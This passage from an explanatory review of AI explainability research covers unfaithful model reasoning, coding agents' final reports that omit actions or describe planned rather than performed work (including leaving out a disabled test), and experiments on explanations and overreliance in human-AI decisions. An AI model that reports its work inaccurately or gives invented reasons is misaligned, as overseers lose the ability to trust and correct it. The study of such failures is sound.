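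Written reasoning can fail in the same way without a planted hint. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a story, Qwen3-8B always included the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

Looking inside the model is not yet a substitute. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three tools that translate a model's internal values into words or labelled features, but none improved its predictions. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour but almost never showed that one led to the other.

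### What an agent leaves out of its report

A coding agent usually finishes with a message about what it did. The software around the agent also logs every action, so researchers can compare the two. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, did this for 5,851 sessions in which developers used agents on their own projects. The final message referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only the type of each action, such as reading or editing a file.

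The first figure sounds worse than it is, because the average session contained about 65 actions and the average message made about four claims. Since the method matched each claim to at most one action, most messages could not have covered much of the log. Nobody would want a message that listed every file the agent had read, either. But a reader can't tell a harmless omission from an important one. For example, the message about the booking website could leave out the disabled test as easily as a file the agent had only read.

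Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether messages describe the plan instead of the work. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but in fact reads the file, edits it twice and stops. Its message says that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both claims match the plan, but only one matches the log. The researchers score this as:

match with plan − match with log = 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5

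A positive score means that the message resembles the plan more than it resembles the work. Scores were not generally positive, but they rose as agents departed further from their plans, so a message is least dependable when the work did not go as expected.

The study doesn't establish how often agents make false claims. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim, and the researchers checked 99 of its judgements by hand. The model had accepted 66 of those claims, while the human reader accepted 36. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusion from the model's judgements. A company that plans to have one language model check another's reports should first compare a sample of the checker's judgements with a human reader's.

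### Logs, sources and reruns

Designers can answer many questions about an agent without relying on its own account. For the agent that worked on the booking website, the answers could come from these places:

| Question | Where a checkable answer could come from |
|---|---|
| What did it do? | The log, grouped into a few steps |
| What else did it do? | Logged changes outside the files or tasks the user named |
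| What will it do next? | The plan, with a pause before any action that nobody can undo |
| Why did it switch off the test? | The test results it received just before, or reruns |
| What if I had told it to leave the tests alone? | A rerun with that instruction |
| Can I undo it? | A saved copy of the earlier version |

A complete log is too long to be a good answer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies in which people found plain lists of actions cumbersome to check, and a better interface improved their confidence more than their accuracy. Software can at least put the riskiest actions first. Only 1,148 of the 355,942 actions in the coding sessions matched a pattern for hard-to-reverse commands, such as deleting a whole folder. That is about one for every five sessions, few enough to show them all.

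The plan is a weaker source than the log, because agents don't always state a plan and can depart from one when they do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could identify a plan in only about half of the sessions. To answer "What will it do next?", a designer may have to make the agent write a plan and have the software stop the agent before it departs from that plan.

The log can also help answer some Why questions. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes a method that checks, at each step, whether the agent acts as though it has met a requirement and what evidence it had. The method separates outside evidence, such as a tool's output, from the agent's own notes. Suppose an agent books a hotel room that has to be refundable. If the evidence is the hotel's page, the user can check it. If the only evidence is the agent's own note that the room is "probably refundable", the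 user should know that before paying. The method shows whether the choice had any support, but not why the model chose that hotel.

Sources serve the same purpose for factual claims. The person whose agent invented courses would have spotted the problem at once if the agent had needed to link to each course's page. A link helps only if the page supports the claim, so software should store the passage the agent read and show it beside the claim. A source still doesn't explain why an agent chose its answer, since the agent may have found the page after choosing.

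For Why, What if and "How to be that", the most dependable method is to change the input and run the model again. The user could ask the chatbot which change to the input would have led to a different answer, and the software could test that change before showing it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models are better at naming such changes. In one version of the test, where prompts guided models with a rationale, the proposed changes became smaller and closer to the reasons people would give. They also changed the answer less often, so a designer who judged them only by how convincing they looked would have chosen the worse prompt.

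One rerun is rarely enough, because language models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model recommends a certain hotel 60% of the time. If the user removes an irrelevant detail and asks again, there is a 40% chance of a different hotel, and the user may conclude that the detail mattered. Karvonen and colleagues measured each change over 30 responses and tried 5 to 15 changes for each behaviour. A full investigation cost $1 to $2 with a leading model, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. That is too slow and expensive for every casual question, but the expense is small when someone wants to know why their job application was rejected.

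Reruns are harder for agents. An agent that repeats its work on the booking website might email the hotel's guests a second time, so the rerun has to happen in a copy of the system where its actions have no outside effect. Websites and files may also have changed since the first run, so a different result may not come from the changed instruction. Designers can reduce this problem by saving each tool's output and replaying it until the agent does something new.

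## Whether answering users' questions improves their decisions

An explanation can be accurate and answer a person's question without improving that person's decision. A loan officer who sees a computer's recommendation has to decide whether to follow it. An explanation helps only if it leads the officer to accept more good recommendations or reject more bad ones. On average, explanations have improved such decisions slightly or not at all, and some have led people to accept more wrong advice.

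### Four outcomes that can move apart

Studies describe an explanation as helpful when it improves any of four things, which researchers measure in different ways.

| Outcome | Common measure | How a high score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of how clear, complete or useful the explanation is | People can like an explanation that teaches them nothing |
| Understanding | Predictions of the system's output in new cases, or test questions about the model | People can understand a model and still miss its mistakes |
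| Trust that matches accuracy | How often people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice | Someone who accepts everything gets a perfect score on the correct advice |
| Better decisions | The share of correct decisions, with and without explanations | An average can hide gains in some cases and losses in others |

*Features of Explainability* (2022) describes an experiment in which 127 volunteers, like those in Celar and Byrne's first experiment, preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations but predicted the system's decisions no better with them. This experiment also included a group given no explanations, who predicted less accurately than people who saw counterfactuals. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) examines software that chooses actions from its stated beliefs and goals. Answers that compared the chosen action with an alternative raised trust, although people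 did not consistently prefer them to full explanations.

Objective tests of understanding are better than ratings, but they need careful design. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) asked people which three features had most influenced their own decision, and scored how closely the answer matched the model's ranking. Someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) asked multiple-choice questions about how a model behaved, and separate ones about where it made large errors. The questions about errors come closer to testing what a person needs to know to correct the model.

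To measure whether people's trust in an AI matches its accuracy, researchers often have them decide alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answers. The researchers calculate how often people switch from a wrong first answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, while always ignoring it gives the reverse.

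### Explanations with nothing in them

In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go first at a library photocopier. For a small job, 60% of people agreed when the researcher gave no reason and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information because everyone at a photocopier has to make copies.

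Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with IT backgrounds planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones and ten saw real ones. When the app asked for personal details, the empty explanation was that they were "necessary for the algorithm", and the real one was that the algorithm used them to calculate the mother's calorie and nutrient needs.

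| People out of ten who… | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| agreed that they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad that the app recommended | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Six people in the real-explanation group felt they understood the processing, and four of them agreed strongly that they did. Eight people in the empty-explanation group also felt they understood it, though none agreed strongly, and the text they read contained almost no information about it.

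Eiband and colleagues had ten people per group and reported the results without significance tests. One of the explanations meant to be empty also promised that the user would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result, so they may have responded to the promise rather than to the mere presence of a reason.

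The effect didn't appear in an experiment described in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), where neither meaningful nor random explanations raised the trust people reported. The explanations lowered trust in a very accurate classifier and made no difference to trust in a very bad one. A user who can see a system's mistakes may care less about its explanations than someone planning meals who can't check the advice.

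Eiband and colleagues suggest that future experiments include a group that receives empty explanations. Without such a group, researchers may credit the content of an explanation with an effect that any text would have had.

### Accepting more advice, good and bad

He and colleagues tested several question types together by asking 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants decided alone, then saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also get answers to six types of question from the XAI Question Bank: Why, Why not, What if, How, How to be that and How to still be this.

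These groups differed in how they got the answers. One used a dashboard, one used a chat with fixed choices, one used a similar chat that also referred back to the person's own reasons, and one could type questions to a chat assistant built on the language model GPT-4.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Fixed chat | Fixed chat using the person's reasons | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
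| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong answer | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average session, in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The differences in accuracy were close to significant but did not reach it. All the groups with explanations were significantly worse than the advice-only group at keeping a correct answer. The language-model chat group was the worst at this, significantly worse than the dashboard group. Only the group with the fixed chat was significantly better than the advice-only group at switching to correct advice. The tests don't support the paper's further claim, in its abstract, that chat improves understanding. The dashboard and the two fixed chats did not differ significantly, and the language-model group did worse than all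 three on the feature-ranking measure.

A small calculation shows how overreliance can leave accuracy nearly unchanged:

change in correct decisions = a × A − (1 − k) × B

A is the number of cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, and a is the share of those in which the person switches. B is the number of cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, and k is the share of those in which the person keeps their answer. If a person faces cases with A = 4 and B = 2, then at the rates in the table, the AI's advice alone adds about 0.5 correct decisions, advice with the fixed chat adds 0.9, and advice with the language-model chat adds 0.1.

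With a worse AI, there might be three cases of each kind. The advice alone would then reduce the number of correct decisions by about 0.2, the fixed chat by 0.5 and the language-model chat by 1.2. An interface that mostly makes people follow the AI's advice more often can therefore look useful in a test with a good model but do harm when the model gets worse.

### What the reviews found

Reviews that pool many experiments usually express results as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. In the loan experiment, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was 11 percentage points, so a standardised difference of 0.09 would mean about one more correct decision per hundred.

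Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (an effect size of −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either result. The gain over people alone was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should put less effort into explanations and more into how people and AI divide the work.

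That comparison is indirect, because experiments with explanations may also have had harder tasks or weaker models. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, used a stricter comparison, with control groups from the same experiments who received AI advice without an explanation. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved accuracy by 0.09. The improvement was 0.05 (not significant) in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The true effect is therefore probably below 0.09.

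Single experiments are usually far too small to detect a difference of 0.09, which would take roughly 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of success. He and colleagues had about 61 per group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.5. A single result of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence against a small benefit, but the pooled results make a large average benefit unlikely.

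A newer review is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find papers and extract their results, and the review now covers 420 papers on generative AI. The gain over people alone was larger where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But this result again comes from comparing different experiments, and the researchers, who call the analysis exploratory, tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

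If the difference is real, one possible reason, which the review did not test, is that a language model's explanation often contains information about the task itself. A person who asks why a contract clause is risky can learn some law from the answer, whereas someone looking at a bar chart of a loan model's features learns much less about lending.

### Why answers against counterfactuals

Haag also compared types of explanation, each measured against AI advice alone.

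| Explanation | Questions it answers | Effect on accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Why, Why not and How | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | What else is like this? | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | Mostly How to be that | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only feature attribution had a significant benefit, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. The range for counterfactuals is so wide that they could be either better or worse than attribution. Haag's grouping also combines Why, Why not and How, so it can't show whether a good Why not answer helps more than a plain Why answer.

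The average for feature attribution includes some poor results. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) found that attributions helped people only marginally in their task and sometimes led to worse decisions. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes an experiment in which attributions increased reliance on the AI whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who saw attributions did worse than people without AI. When people saw similar examples instead, they and the AI together outperformed either alone. Examples may help because people can compare the cases themselves, as some birdwatchers wanted to do with photos.

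Small changes in a counterfactual can also affect reliance. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares counterfactuals that name one value with those that name a range. For the refused loan applicant, these could be "with an income of 31,000" and "with any income of 30,000 or more". Only the ranges significantly raised reliance compared with no explanation, and the effect disappeared when the researchers hid important features. This result alone doesn't show that ranges lead to better decisions.

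*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* reviews earlier user studies and found mixed support for counterfactuals in general. In one of those studies, neither counterfactuals nor examples improved people's accuracy, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. These results give a team no good reason to expect that answering either "Why" or "How to be that" will produce better decisions than the other in every setting.

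### Three accounts of the weak results

Explanations may fail to help because people don't engage with them. Kruschel and colleagues give this as one possible reason for the results of their study, in which 42 people predicted bicycle rentals with help from a deliberately poor model. Everyone saw charts of how each feature affected the model's predictions. Some could also ask a chat assistant about the charts, while others had a fixed list of questions and answers, based partly on what people had asked in a pretest. The chat users did no better than those with the list at predicting rentals, understanding the model or finding its errors, and both groups made only modest use of the help.

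He and colleagues also cite earlier research in which requiring people to think before they accepted advice reduced overreliance. But people using their own chat interfaces had to view at least two kinds of explanation for each applicant, and they still accepted more wrong advice. People can evidently spend time looking at explanations without questioning the advice. He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding, which would also fit the ratings that empty explanations received in the nutrition app.

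Another account is that checking an explanation takes more effort than it is worth. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, a check takes two minutes, and checking catches half of the errors. A person would then catch, on average, one error for every 40 minutes of checking. That is worthwhile for a mortgage but not for sorting holiday photos, so ignoring the explanation can be a sensible choice.

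The loan experiment fits this account, since sessions with explanations took 12 to 40 minutes longer and brought no significant gain in accuracy. Haag cites a medical-image experiment by Herm in which Why and Why not answers took less mental effort than How and How to be that answers and led to better performance. The bicycle experiment is harder to interpret, because participants used the help only modestly even though they could earn a bonus larger than their basic pay for accurate predictions. They may have overlooked the help or decided it wasn't worth the trouble. Researchers could test which is true by keeping the explanations the same and varying the reward for correct decisions, because people who weigh the effort against the reward should check more when the reward is larger.

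Checking an AI's answer also takes knowledge that the explanation may not supply. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. With bird photos, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This seems plausible and fits the Merlin heatmap, which revealed a mistake to a user who already knew what to look for.

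The account closest to the idea of designing around questions is that many explanations answer questions users did not ask. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* offers some support, suggesting that people may not have preferred contrastive answers in some scenarios because they had never expected the alternative in the comparison. Haag makes a broader argument from cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform best when information comes in a form that suits the task. A counterfactual might suit someone exploring how a system works but slow down someone who has to classify a picture quickly. However, Haag did not measure fit, so the theory is only an interpretation of the results.

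The loan experiment counts against a simple version of this account. People with the language-model chat could type any question, yet they became the most likely to give up a correct answer. But the suggested questions all concerned the reasons for the AI's advice. He et al. left out the question bank's Performance category, which covers the mistakes a system is likely to make. Someone deciding whether to follow advice mainly needs to know whether it is wrong, and even a faithful explanation of the model's reasons may not reveal that.

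### Lay people, artificial tasks and unselected explanations

Defenders of explanations can argue that the experiments tested them under poor conditions. Many participants were lay people working online, on tasks that meant little to them, with explanations researchers chose because the software already existed. This argument has some merit, since crowdworkers produced 164 of the 370 results in the 2024 review. According to the review, the tasks and people studied may not represent real use. In *AutoAnalysis*, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did, although this result covers the benefit of AI in general, not of explanations.

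Experts can also rely too much on a system's advice. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) describes a large study in which clinicians used a simulated decision aid. Written explanations led to severe overreliance, but they could help when combined with highlighted areas of the image. Explanations were most useful when their quality matched the quality of the advice. Doctors can catch wrong advice more easily when the explanation is weak than when it is convincing.

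Haag's review also excludes experiments on some of the uses for which explanations seem most promising. It omits those in which people saw explanations only after a decision, to help with the next one, and those in which people predicted what a model would do. The 2009 experiment on context-aware applications was of the second kind, and people clearly learned something from its Why answers. An explanation may improve someone's knowledge of a system over weeks without improving their current decision, and most of these experiments were too short to show whether that knowledge improves later decisions.

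### Has anyone tested the design processes?

None of the experiments and reviews above, and none of the published accounts of the Freeletics coach, the intensive-care tool or the hospital risk predictor, compares a system designed through a question-based process with one designed without it. The study by He and colleagues comes closest, because the researchers chose their explanations from the question bank. But they did not ask loan officers what they wanted to know, and their comparison group had no explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of choosing explanations by question from the effect of having any. The fixed questions and answers in the bicycle experiment came partly from users' own questions, but the experiment had no group without help.

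A proper test would need several design teams using each method, because a difference between two teams could reflect which had the better designer. All the teams would design explanations for the same model. The researchers would then randomly assign users to see one of the designs, empty explanations, or advice alone, and count users' decisions separately for right and wrong advice.

The test would also need many users. If a better process improved decisions by only 0.09, an online test with a few hundred people would probably miss the improvement. A company with a popular product could run the test much more easily by giving different designs to thousands of its ordinary users. It could also test a shorter process, in which a team spends an afternoon with the question bank and interviews nobody. The interviews and redesigns in the full process would be justified only if it improved decisions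 more than the shorter one did.
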